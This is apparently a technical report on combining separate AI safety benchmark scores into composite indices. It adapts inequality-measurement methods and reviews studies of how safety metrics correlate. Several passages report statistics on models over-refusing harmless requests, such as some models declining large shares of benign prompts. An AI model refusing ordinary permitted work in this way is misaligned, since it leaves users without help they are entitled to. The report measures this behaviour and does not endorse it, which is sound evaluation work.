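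The version with the root is the two-step EDE. Seth proves that, among formulas that add up transformed scores within each unit, only this one meets seven basic requirements. One is that doubling every score doubles the result. Another is that the overall result must rise if one group's result rises and the others stay the same, which would also be reasonable to require of a safety score. These requirements do not determine β or ε, or whether they should differ.

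Seth's main argument for making them differ is practical. A policymaker has one dollar to spend on one dimension of one person's life and wants to raise the overall score as much as possible. If a dollar buys the same small gain everywhere, the value of spending it on metric j for unit i is proportional to

wⱼ × xᵢⱼ^(−β) × Uᵢ^(β−ε)

The factor xᵢⱼ^(−β) gives priority to low scores on the metric itself. The factor Uᵢ^(β−ε) gives priority to units with low combined scores if ε is greater than β, and to units with high combined scores if β is greater than ε. If the parameters are equal, the second factor is 1, and the unit's other scores don't affect the decision.

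In one of Seth's examples, two people both score 30 for health. The first scores 80 for both education and income, while the second scores 40 for both. When β and ε are equal, improving either person's health counts the same. With β = 0 and ε = 1, a gain for the second person counts 1.7 times as much, because they are worse off overall. With β = 1 and ε = 0, a gain for the first person counts 1.6 times as much, because better health is worth more to someone with the education and income to use it. An AI developer faces the same decision when two groups of users get equally unsafe answers but only one of them also gets unhelpful ones.

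Equal parameters can also direct help to someone who is doing well overall. For example, suppose one person scores 80, 20 and 80, and another scores 30, 40 and 40. Any index with β and ε equal and above zero gives priority to the score of 20, however high that person's other scores are. Seth does not consider this wrong in every case, but objects to an index that always gives this result. The inequality-adjusted Human Development Index is one such index.

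UNDP does use unequal parameters in another measure, the Gender Inequality Index, which Seth and Santos describe as based on Seth's work. The index takes a geometric mean of outcomes for women and another for men, then takes the harmonic mean of the two, so β = 1 and ε = 2. This doesn't require a survey that covers every outcome for the same individuals, because the units are two groups, and group averages can come from different sources. An evaluator could do the same for groups of users, but this would reveal dependence between the groups and not within them.

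The evidence that this choice matters in practice is more modest. Seth calculated development scores for the 32 states of Mexico from a 2000 census sample of 9.7 million people. To isolate the effect of dependence, Seth rearranged Tabasco's data until they were comonotonic. Neither the ordinary Human Development Index nor an index with β and ε both equal to 3 changed. With β = 2 and ε = 4, Tabasco's score fell from 0.254 to 0.244, and its rank fell from 14th to 15th. This 4 per cent loss is small for a change from the actual pairing to the most extreme one, perhaps partly because the actual outcomes were already positively related. The health figures were also municipal averages, which hid any link between health and income within a municipality.

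The literature often describes the rule in terms of substitutes and complements, which can be confusing. Seth defines dimensions as substitutes when ε is greater than β, and says that higher dependence is harmful when dimensions are substitutes and beneficial when they are complements. The dimensions in the Mexican calculation are substitutes by this definition, but at β = 2 a high score makes up rather poorly for a low one, which is closer to the everyday meaning of complements. Seth and Santos report that the connection between complementarity and dependence is still disputed, and that Bosmans and colleagues have shown that a dislike of dependence can be compatible with complementarity. An evaluator can avoid the confusion by comparing β and ε directly.

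A more serious limitation is that β is the same for every pair of metrics, although some metrics depend on each other and others are valuable separately. Seth acknowledges this and adds that a score that responds to dependence cannot be divided into contributions from each metric. For example, a developer could not calculate a unique number of points that jailbreak resistance added to the composite, because the value of that metric to each unit depends on the unit's other scores.

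## Computing bounds when the metrics were never measured together

An evaluator has to know how the metrics are paired to apply the rule about dependence, but published results usually omit this. The evaluator can still calculate a range of composite scores from the separate results. Decancq and Jordá's method excludes negative dependence, but a small change makes the range valid under any dependence.

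### The dependence band

Decancq and Jordá first had to estimate the marginal distribution of each metric. They then calculated one result under independence and another under comonotonicity. The interval between these two results is the dependence band.

This step took most of their effort, because they had only summary statistics for each country. They fitted a flexible four-parameter curve to average income and the shares of income going to different parts of the population, fitted another curve to the proportions of people reaching each level of schooling, and took the distribution of lifespans from life tables. They then combined the countries' distributions, weighting each by population. An evaluator with raw scores can skip this, since the list of scores on a metric is its marginal distribution. The pass rate on a pass/fail metric also determines its marginal distribution, but the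 average of a graded metric does not, because many distributions share the same average.

To calculate the comonotonic end, the evaluator sorts each metric's scores from highest to lowest, puts the sorted lists side by side, and treats each row as a unit. For the independent end, the evaluator treats every combination of one score from each list as a unit. Two lists of 200 scores produce 40,000 combinations, but five lists produce 320 billion. With that many, the evaluator can shuffle each list many times and average U^(1−ε) over all the shuffles before taking the final root. If the lists have different lengths, the evaluator can replace each one with the same number of evenly spaced percentiles.

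This arithmetic works on any set of lists, even those with no real connection, such as the item scores from HELM Safety's five benchmarks. But the bounds are meaningful only if a real joint distribution exists, so the lists need to contain scores for the same users, groups or topics.

### Dependence between the two ends

Decancq and Jordá also calculate the index for intermediate levels of dependence, using a mixture of the two copulas:

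C = (1 − ω)·Π + ω·M

Here Π is the independence copula, M is the comonotonic copula, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. In effect, a share ω of the units have the same rank on every metric, and the rest have independent ranks. If the scores are continuous, ω equals Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the units' ranks on any two metrics.

An evaluator who has already calculated both ends of the band needs no further pairing. The composite averages U^(1−ε) over units, so the average for the mixture is a weighted average of the values at the two ends:

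EDE(ω)^(1−ε) = (1 − ω)·EDE(independent)^(1−ε) + ω·EDE(comonotonic)^(1−ε)

At ε = 1, the same relationship holds for the logarithms of the EDEs. In the example with three groups of users, where β = 0 and ε = 2, the score was 0.544 under independence and 0.491 under comonotonicity. At ω = 0.5, the formula gives 0.516.

Different pairings with the same rank correlation can give different scores, so an evaluator who knows only the rank correlation can't treat the formula's result as the model's score. The mixture is better suited to finding how much dependence would overturn a conclusion.

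Decancq and Jordá used it this way. Between 1980 and 2015, the one-metric Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 fell by 36 per cent for income, 44 per cent for education and 60 per cent for lifespan. (Their text gives 58 per cent for education, but the fall from 0.322 to 0.179 in their table is 44 per cent.) The change in overall inequality is less certain. As the rule about dependence implies, their band narrows to a single line when ε equals β, and its ends swap when β is larger. At β = 0 and ε = 1.5, the band is so wide that they cannot rule out constant inequality over the whole period.

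They then asked how much dependence would have had to change for that to be true. If ω was 0 in 1980, a rise to 0.73 by 2015 would have cancelled the entire fall in inequality. The evidence they cite for links between income, education and health suggests that ω was already above 0 in 1980, so it would have had to end above 0.73. At β = 1 and ε = 1.5, inequality fell however ω changed.

### Where the band fails

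Assuming independence gives a true bound only if there is no negative dependence. Decancq and Jordá acknowledge possible exceptions to this condition, such as people in physically demanding jobs who may earn well but have poor health.

The earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 on two metrics shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. At β = 0 and ε = 1, the index is 0.039 under independence and 0.077 under comonotonicity, which gives a band of composite scores from 0.600 to 0.624. But if the metrics are countermonotonic, every unit has a combined score of 0.65, so the index is 0 and the composite score is 0.650. An evaluator who published the band as bounds would then exclude the correct score.

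### Bounds that hold under any dependence

The repair is to replace the independent end with another number that needs only the marginals. The composite score is a power mean of the units' combined scores, with parameter ε. A power mean never rises when its parameter rises, because a higher parameter gives more weight to low values. If ε is greater than β, lowering it to β can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged. When ε equals β, the pairing has no effect. The result, B, is an upper bound on the score:

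B = [ w₁·E₁^(1−β) + w₂·E₂^(1−β) + … + wₘ·Eₘ^(1−β) ]^(1/(1−β))

E₁ to Eₘ are the EDEs of the separate metrics, each calculated with ε = β. At β = 1, B is their weighted geometric mean. UNDP calculates the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index this way, but here the result is only a bound on the score. If ε is less than β, increasing ε to β can only lower the score, so B is a lower bound.

The comonotonic score is the bound on the other side, because the swaps behind the rule about dependence always end in that arrangement. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, review the most extreme forms of dependence and give a general version of this result for any number of variables. The composite score therefore has these bounds:

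- if ε > β, comonotonic score ≤ composite score ≤ B
- if ε < β, B ≤ composite score ≤ comonotonic score.

For the scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the numbers are as follows.

| Parameters | Comonotonic | Independent | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, ε = 1 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.650 |
| β = 1, ε = 2 | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.600 |
| β = 1, ε = 0 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.600 |

In every row, the interval between the comonotonic score and B is about twice as wide as the band because it also allows for negative dependence. To get bounds on the index, the evaluator divides each end of the interval by the combined score of the average unit, here 0.65, and subtracts the result from 1. At β = 0, B is the average score, so the lower bound on the index is 0 and adds no information. At β = 1 and ε = 2, the index is at least 0.077 whatever the dependence.

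The composite can equal the bound B only if some pairing gives every unit the same combined score, because two power means with different parameters are equal only when all the values are the same. With two metrics, this requires the spread of one to mirror the spread of the other, as in the example. If the second metric were 0.7 for half the units and 0.6 for the other half, B would still be 0.650 in the first row, but no pairing would give a composite above 0.642.

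With only two metrics, an evaluator can avoid this looseness by sorting one list from highest to lowest, sorting the other from lowest to highest, and matching them in order. This countermonotonic pairing always gives the exact end of the range.

### Three or more metrics

Three or more metrics can't all rank the units in opposite orders, so there is usually no single most negative arrangement to calculate.

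Puccetti and Wang describe an exception that is relevant to safety tests, where many units get the highest possible score. If the shares of units that fall short of the maximum on each metric add up to 100 per cent or less, it is possible that no unit falls short on more than one metric. Suppose the pass rates on three metrics are 90, 80 and 70 per cent. The failure rates add up to 60 per cent, so 60 per cent of units could fail exactly one metric and the other 40 per cent could pass all three. With equal weights, β = 0 and ε = 0.5, this arrangement scores 0.792. The comonotonic score is 0.705, the independent score is 0.778, and B is 0.800. The exact range is therefore 0.705 to 0.792.

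When failures are too common for this, the evaluator needs the arrangement that makes the combined scores as equal as possible. Puccetti and Wang use the term joint mix for variables whose sum is constant. For example, if three groups of users score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, in some order, on each of three metrics, each group could be best on one metric, in the middle on another and worst on the third. At β = 0, every group would then have a combined score of 0.6, and the composite would equal B.

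There is no known general test for whether such an arrangement exists, but some conditions are easy to check. Among the weighted terms wⱼ·x^(1−β) that the formula adds up, the widest range must not exceed the sum of the other ranges, because otherwise the other terms can't offset it. For pass/fail metrics with equal weights, *Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property* (2025) implies that a constant sum is possible whenever the pass rates add up to a whole number. For example, pass rates of 90, 80 and 30 per cent add up to 2, so every item could pass on exactly two of the three metrics.

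In other cases, the evaluator can search for a good arrangement with the rearrangement algorithm. Bernard and McLeish (2015), in *Algorithms for Finding Copulas Minimizing Convex Functions of Sums*, describe the standard version and several improvements. Applied to a composite, it starts from a table of the weighted terms, or of weighted logarithms if β = 1, and works as follows:

1. Leave out the first column and add up the remaining columns in each row.
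2. Reorder the first column so that its largest value is in the row with the smallest total, its second largest is in the row with the second smallest total, and so on.
3. Do the same for each of the other columns, and keep going round until nothing changes.

Each reordering reduces the variance of the row totals or leaves it unchanged. The table below shows the algorithm applied to four topics and three metrics, with equal weights and β = 0, starting from the comonotonic arrangement.

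| Topic | Scores at the start | Combined score | Scores at the end | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.70 |

The algorithm needs only two reorderings here, one of the first column and one of the second. At ε = 1, they raise the score from 0.668 to 0.6996, while the independent score is 0.690 and B is 0.7000. The final arrangement is possible and no score can exceed B, so the highest possible score is between 0.6996 and 0.7000, which is precise enough for practical purposes.

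The gap will not always be this small, because the algorithm can stop before it finds the best arrangement. Finding that arrangement is NP-complete even with three columns, so no known method is both fast and certain to succeed on large tables. Trying every arrangement is also impractical, since a table with ten rows and six columns has about 6 × 10³² of them. Bernard and McLeish give an example with four rows and four columns where the standard algorithm stops because no single column can be improved, although reordering two columns together would help. Their block version allows this by splitting the columns into two groups and reordering the rows of one group as a whole, but it can also stop too early. In another of their examples, no split allows an improvement and the variance of the row totals is 0.043, but a different arrangement has a variance of 0.

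They also developed a randomised version that is guaranteed to find the best arrangement eventually. A simpler precaution is to run the standard algorithm from many random starting points and keep the best result. Either way, the result is a score the model could have, and only B is a guaranteed bound. Reporting both the result and B lets readers see how much the search might have missed.

### Pass/fail metrics

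For two pass/fail metrics, the two pass rates and the share of items that pass on both determine the joint distribution. That share fixes the copula's value at only one point, so any two copulas that agree there fit the data equally well. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) concludes that it is never possible to separate the copula from the marginals in such data. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a copula from one model's pass/fail results and apply it to a second model with different pass rates, because copulas that fit the first model equally well may give different answers for the second.

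Correlations are also harder to interpret when scores are discrete. *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) notes that Spearman's correlation then has a narrower range than −1 to 1. If 90 per cent of items pass one metric and 80 per cent pass the other, the correlation must lie between −0.17, when no item fails both, and 0.67, when every item that fails the first also fails the second. A correlation of −0.15 would look weak but be close to the minimum.

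The mixture copula still works here, but ω no longer equals the correlation. According to *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), mixing independence and comonotonicity can reproduce any positively dependent pass/fail data. At the same two pass rates, the joint pass rate is 72 per cent under independence and 80 per cent under comonotonicity. A joint pass rate of 76 per cent is halfway between them, so ω is 0.5, but the correlation is 0.33.

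Working with the possible patterns of passes and failures is simpler than using copulas. There are 2ᵐ patterns for m metrics, and each has a known combined score. The average of U^(1−ε) is a weighted sum of the unknown shares of items with each pattern. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing such sums, gives exact bounds on this average as long as no term is infinite.

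*Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski, 2026) applies this method to thirteen yes/no measures of deprivation, which can form 8,192 patterns. It counts a household as poor if its weighted deprivations add up to more than a third of the maximum. Assuming that deprivations are independent within each municipality gives a poverty rate of 5.01 per cent, but the data are consistent with any rate from 2.01 to 17.44 per cent. The independence estimate is much closer to the lower end, even though deprivations usually cluster in the same households. Reporting only that estimate would probably have understated poverty and would have hidden most of the uncertainty.

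They narrowed the range by calculating bounds for each municipality and adding them up. An evaluator can do the same with topics. Suppose half the items are about fraud and half about privacy. On the first metric, 95 per cent of the fraud items and 65 per cent of the privacy items pass, and on the second metric these rates are reversed. Both metrics have an overall pass rate of 80 per cent, so the share of items that pass both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. But within each topic that share must be between 60 and 65 per cent, so the overall share must be too. The evaluator needs only each metric's pass rate on each topic, so no item has to be scored on both metrics.

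Tabri (2026) proves in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* that records with missing scores can also narrow the range when the overall marginals are known. In one example, the marginals alone allow up to 20 per cent of families to stay in the poorest fifth for three generations. Adding incomplete records, each with at most one generation's income, lowers the limit to 11.25 per cent.

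### Comparing two models

If the ranges of two models don't overlap, the one with the higher range has the higher composite score, whatever the dependence in either model. Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski could rank only 517 of 3,160 pairs of municipalities (16 per cent) this way. They count each pair in both directions, which gives a total of 6,320. Testing more items would not necessarily narrow the ranges, because they are wide due to the fact that the metrics were not measured together. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to both ends of each range.

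When the ranges overlap, it would be arbitrary to rank the models by the midpoints of their ranges or by the scores they would get if their metrics were independent. It is better to check whether the order holds when both models have the same dependence between metrics. Evaluators should state this extra assumption. Two models tested on the same topics may struggle with the same ones, but if one refuses requests much more readily, its metrics may be related differently.

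Under this assumption, if one model's sorted scores are at least as high as the other's at every rank on every metric, its composite score is at least as high under any shared copula. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate both models' composite scores under independence and comonotonicity. If the same model leads in both cases, it leads at every ω in between, because EDE^(1−ε) is linear in ω for both models.

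For example, suppose Model G scores 0.9 for half its users and 0.4 for the rest on each of two metrics, while Model H scores 0.75 and 0.5. The results at β = 0 and ε = 1 are as follows.

| | Comonotonic | Independent | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.650 |
| Model H | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.625 |

Model G leads when ω is below 0.32, and Model H leads when it is higher. Model G also leads when dependence is negative, by up to 0.025. A buyer who believes that the same users usually get poor results on both metrics should therefore prefer Model H.

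In *Multidimensional Poverty*, the World Bank researchers Decerf, Ferrando and Menyhert go further and suggest assuming one fixed value for the unobserved part of the joint distribution, so that every comparison has an answer. In *Fusing Data Sources to Measure Multidimensional Poverty*, Brunckhorst, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 571 household surveys from 112 countries to test a method for combining separate data sources, and report that the method predicted poverty accurately. They could check this because those surveys had recorded the outcomes together. An evaluator would need a similar collection of jointly measured safety results before relying on an assumed value.

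When the metrics were never measured together, a reasonable rule is to rank two models outright only if their ranges of possible scores don't overlap. If the ranges overlap but one model leads under comonotonicity, under independence and under the most negative arrangement the evaluator can find, the report can rank that model first, provided it states the assumption that both models have similar dependence between metrics. If the lead changes across these cases, the report should call the comparison undecided and give the value of ω at which the lead changes, if there is one. The evaluator can then measure both metrics on a sample of the same units to find out which side of that value the models are on.

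## Testing the dependence assumption on safety benchmarks

The dependence band assumes that the metrics are not negatively related. For safety metrics, most of the evidence on this is correlations across AI models, and it contradicts the assumption for the central pair of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The sign of such a correlation depends on whether higher scores are better or worse on each metric. Converting two failure rates to success rates leaves their correlation unchanged, but converting only one reverses the sign. Unless otherwise noted, the correlations below are between scores where higher is better.

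### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

The broadest study is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by four researchers, two of them from the UK AI Security Institute. They ran 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total and collected one response per item. They then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for each item's difficulty and how well it distinguishes between models of different ability. The correlations between benchmarks come from the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

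| Benchmarks | What they reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | both reward refusing harmful requests | 0.89 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | refusing harmful requests; handling harm in a medical context | 0.58 |
| AHB and TruthfulQA | refusing harmful requests in unusual styles; truthful answers | −0.56 |
| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, with OR-Bench-Hard | refusing harmful requests; answering harmless ones | −0.67 to −0.77 |

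The average correlation over all 28 pairs of benchmarks is 0.10. An evaluator who checked only this average would conclude that the metrics are weakly positively related and that the band is safe to use.

The researchers also used factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlations with a few underlying traits. One trait explains 47 per cent of the variance in the models' abilities, two explain 69 per cent, and three explain 77 per cent. They call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A stricter model scores higher on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB but lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01, but has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

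The third trait, contextual harm, is the least certain. One of the statistical criteria supports only two traits, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only ones that score responses by searching for set phrases, so the trait may partly reflect this scoring method.

These results create a second problem for the band, because the mixture copula that Decancq and Jordá use between its two ends gives every pair of metrics the same rank correlation, somewhere from 0 to 1. A single value of ω therefore cannot describe metrics in which one pair correlates at 0.89, another at about zero and a third at −0.77.

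The researchers recommend reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. With the reversal, 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 without it. Reversing the metric makes sense for measuring refusal strictness, but in a safety composite it would reward models for refusing harmless requests. A composite can combine several traits, as the Human Development Index does. Still, the lower correlation shows a practical drawback of leaving the metric unreversed. Negatively correlated metrics partly cancel out when averaged, so the evaluator needs more items to rank models reliably.

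### Two conflicting results on over-refusal

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the central pair. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts, basing the harmful ones mainly on a database of real AI incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia articles about sensitive subjects. They report a rank correlation of 0.84 between a model's safety rate and its over-refusal rate. Over-refusal is a failure, so the correlation between the two success rates is −0.84. Claude 3.5, for example, responded safely to 99.3 per cent of the harmful prompts but answered only 67.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered all the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 55.5 per cent of the harmful ones.

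Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models (models anybody can download). Both metrics are failure rates, so converting them to success rates would leave the correlation unchanged. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts carries essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful ones.

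| | Deniz and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 24, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 21 open-weight, mostly small |
| Prompts | new, chosen to separate models | existing benchmarks, mainly OR-Bench |
| Harmful prompts | 1,768 | 655 in OR-Bench |
| Harmless prompts | 684 | 80,359 in OR-Bench |
| Correlation of success rates | −0.84 | −0.03 |

One study therefore reports strong negative dependence and the other reports none. Neither result supports positive dependence.

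The set of models tested explains much of the gap. The second study's appendix lists results for 22 models, and their correlation on OR-Bench is −0.02, close to the headline figure. Without Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, it is −0.38. Airavata refused 41 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but still complied with 12 per cent of the harmful ones. Repeating the calculation on the other two benchmarks that contain both kinds of prompt gives very different results.

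| Benchmark | All 22 models | Without Airavata |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| OR-Bench | −0.02 | −0.38 |
| ToxiGen | 0.72 | 0.43 |

ToxiGen consists of statements about demographic groups, half of them hateful. Airavata refused 50 per cent of the benign statements, and Jais, a model from the Middle East, refused 31 per cent. They also complied harmfully with 4.2 and 2.4 per cent of the hateful ones, respectively, while most of the other models did so with 0.1 per cent or less.

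A simple model can account for both signs. Suppose models differ in strictness, meaning how readily they refuse anything, and in discernment, meaning how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Extra strictness raises one success rate and lowers the other, while extra discernment raises both. If the two traits are unrelated and each has equally large effects on both rates, then

correlation = (V_d − V_s) / (V_d + V_s)

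where V_d is the variance in success rates due to discernment and V_s is the variance due to strictness. A correlation of −0.84 implies that strictness contributes about 11.5 times as much variance as discernment. A correlation of −0.03 implies that they contribute about equally. This fits the two panels. Recent commercial models can nearly all recognise a harmful request and differ mostly in where they draw the line, whereas a panel that includes Airavata and Jais also differs widely in competence.

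The balance can also change within a family of models. In the Gemma 3 family, the safety rate on the new prompts fell from 93.8 per cent for the smallest model to 85.5 per cent for the largest, while the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 96.3 to 99.7 per cent. The largest model seems to be less strict. Between Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5, harmful compliance on OR-Bench fell from 4.30 to 0.16 per cent with almost no change in over-refusal, which suggests that Qwen 2.5 is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

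The choice of prompts matters because measuring a correlation requires scores that vary between models. On OR-Bench, 10 of the 22 models complied with less than 1 per cent of the harmful prompts, and 9 refused less than 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues avoided this clustering of near-perfect scores by favouring prompts on which about half of the models failed. They used separate models for this selection, so it didn't directly favour any of the models in the final test.

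They also published scores on older, fixed benchmarks for 14 of the models. For these models, the rank correlation between the two success rates is −0.36 on the old prompts and −0.78 on the new ones. Part of this difference may come from the old safety score, which averages seven tests of refusal with two tests of whether the output contains offensive language. Still, ordinary user requests may not produce dependence as strong as prompts chosen to separate models do.

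The judges are another possible explanation for the gap. Both studies used language models to grade the responses, and random grading errors push correlations towards zero. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges and found that their over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across models, but their harmful compliance rates at only 0.356. One judge rated the harmful compliance of Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen at 0.11 per cent and the other at 1.12 per cent. If these correlations measure the reliability of each metric, grading errors would multiply the true correlation between the metrics by √(0.990 × 0.356), or about 0.59. A true correlation of −0.84 would then appear as −0.50, so unreliable grading cannot explain the gap alone. The real shrinkage is probably smaller, because a human check of 50 disagreements on XSTest supported the main judge in 47 of them.

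Both of these studies count a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a success, so the scoring of refusals does not distinguish them. But it may help explain the strong negative correlations in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, whose harmful-request benchmarks mostly reward the refusal itself. When a refusal counts as a success on one metric and a failure on the other, the scoring creates some negative dependence. Grading the content of responses, as OpenAI's researchers did for safe completions, would remove part of it.

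The sample of 21 independent models is also too small for the near-zero correlation to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.03 runs from −0.46 to 0.41, and the interval around −0.38, the correlation without Airavata, runs from −0.70 to 0.06. The two success rates are probably negatively related among models of similar competence, but the relationship weakens or reverses when the sample includes models that are bad at both.

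The scores on the new prompts also allow a direct test of the band. With the 14 models as units, equal weights, β = 0 and ε = 1, the composite for this small market is 0.873. Pairing the same scores independently gives 0.871, and pairing them comonotonically gives 0.866. The actual score is therefore above the band from 0.866 to 0.871, but below 0.876, the upper bound that allows for negative dependence. Violating the dependence assumption doesn't always cause a large error, and here the error is less than 0.003 because most scores are high and ε is moderate.

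### A trade-off that depends on the unit

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as an instruction to increase a patient's medication that doesn't give the new dose. A second language model grades each run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Plaut removed the parts of the benchmark's helpfulness grading instructions that concerned whether the agent had acted safely, because they would have created positive dependence by definition.

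The experiment retrained four open-weight models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. Some versions were trained on pairs that differed in safety, some on pairs that differed in helpfulness, some on one kind and then the other, and some on pairs ranked by the average of both. Across all the retrained versions, changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a single downward-sloping line, with an R² of 0.77 (a correlation of −0.88). Versions trained on both qualities together still followed this line.

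The results look quite different for other units.

| Unit | Relationship between safety and helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Single runs by many different models | almost none (R² = 0.01) |
| 28 models before retraining | correlation of about 0.4 with one grader and 0.5 with the other |
| Retrained versions of four models | correlation of −0.88 |

The second row is calculated from the published scores. It is positive partly because OpenAI's GPT-5 models did well on both metrics, while the weakest open models did poorly on both. An evaluator who used that result to justify the band would be badly wrong about the retrained versions of a single model.

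An agent can get full marks for both metrics by first using its tools to find a safe approach and then completing the task, so the trade-off doesn't follow from how the metrics are defined. The training data included such runs, but the models didn't learn this strategy. Plaut leaves open whether the cause was the training method, the amount of data or something more fundamental. The study covers only four small models, one benchmark and one training method.

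Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, also reports that training techniques meant to improve one dimension of responsible AI consistently degraded others. For example, gains in privacy reduced fairness, and gains in safety reduced accuracy. Negative dependence is therefore likely to be more common when developers compare versions of one model than when buyers compare finished products.

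### Metrics that count one trait twice

Strong positive dependence satisfies the band's assumption, but if two metrics measure the same trait, that trait gets the weight of both. Suppose Model J scores 0.9 on each of two nearly identical tests of refusing harmful requests and 0.5 on answering harmless ones, while Model K scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights and β = 0, Model J leads by 0.77 to 0.73. If the evaluator merges the two similar tests into one metric, Model K leads by 0.75 to 0.70. Changing β does not fix the double counting, because both tests are still in the index.

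Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised an early version of this concern in *Safetywashing*, asking whether safety benchmarks measure anything that general capability benchmarks don't. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the combination of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning test results that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in those results. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

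Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues worried that developers could present capability gains as progress in safety. They also cautioned that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good. In a composite, several metrics that correlate strongly with capability would give it a large weight that nobody had chosen.

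Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) extends this approach to individual questions. It uses the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite. The method receives no information about what each benchmark is meant to measure, and it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning.

Six of the ten safety benchmarks, all tests of harmful requests or jailbreaks, had correlations with the safety dimension of between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value. (The published values are negative, but the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary.) An equally weighted average of the ten benchmarks would therefore put 60 per cent of its weight on largely the same trait.

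Two of the remaining benchmarks mostly track general reasoning, in opposite directions. BBQ, the test of social bias, correlates with reasoning at 0.85, because avoiding a stereotype requires first working out who did what. WMDP, which gives higher scores to models with less dangerous knowledge, correlates at −0.89. If reasoning were the only link, BBQ and WMDP would correlate at about −0.76. A more capable model may answer questions about both bias and pathogens more accurately, which would raise its BBQ score and lower its WMDP score, so safety metrics can be negatively related for reasons other than refusals.

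HELM Safety, the composite of five benchmarks, has both kinds of problem. Deniz and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare its components with safety on their own new prompts across ten models. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| HELM Safety component | Kendall's tau with safety on new prompts |
|---|---|
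| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.65 |
| HarmBench | 0.64 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.42 |
| BBQ | 0.07 |
| XSTest | −0.51 |

Three components correlate positively with safety on the new prompts, BBQ is almost uncorrelated with it, and XSTest correlates negatively because it also penalises over-refusal. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but their signs are consistent with the larger studies.

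The three similar benchmarks carry 60 per cent of the nominal weight, but they have less influence on the ranking because the models score almost the same on all of them except HarmBench. A duplicate metric on which all models score 0.93 raises the composite score but hardly changes the ranking.

In their audit of 81 models, Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench measures a single trait. They fitted statistical models to most of the responses and checked how well each one predicted the rest. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text had a prediction error of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-trait model. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60.

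A likely reason is that reproducing song lyrics depends on what a model has memorised as well as its willingness to refuse. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and Ai2 also found them much less aligned with safety than the rest. Removing them reduced the advantage of separate traits but didn't eliminate it.

The audit also found that mixing traits can distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their overall HarmBench ability, 13 items still favoured one developer's models. When they matched models within each of the three types of request, only one item did. They warn that this doesn't rule out real differences between the developers, because they matched the models using the same items they were testing.

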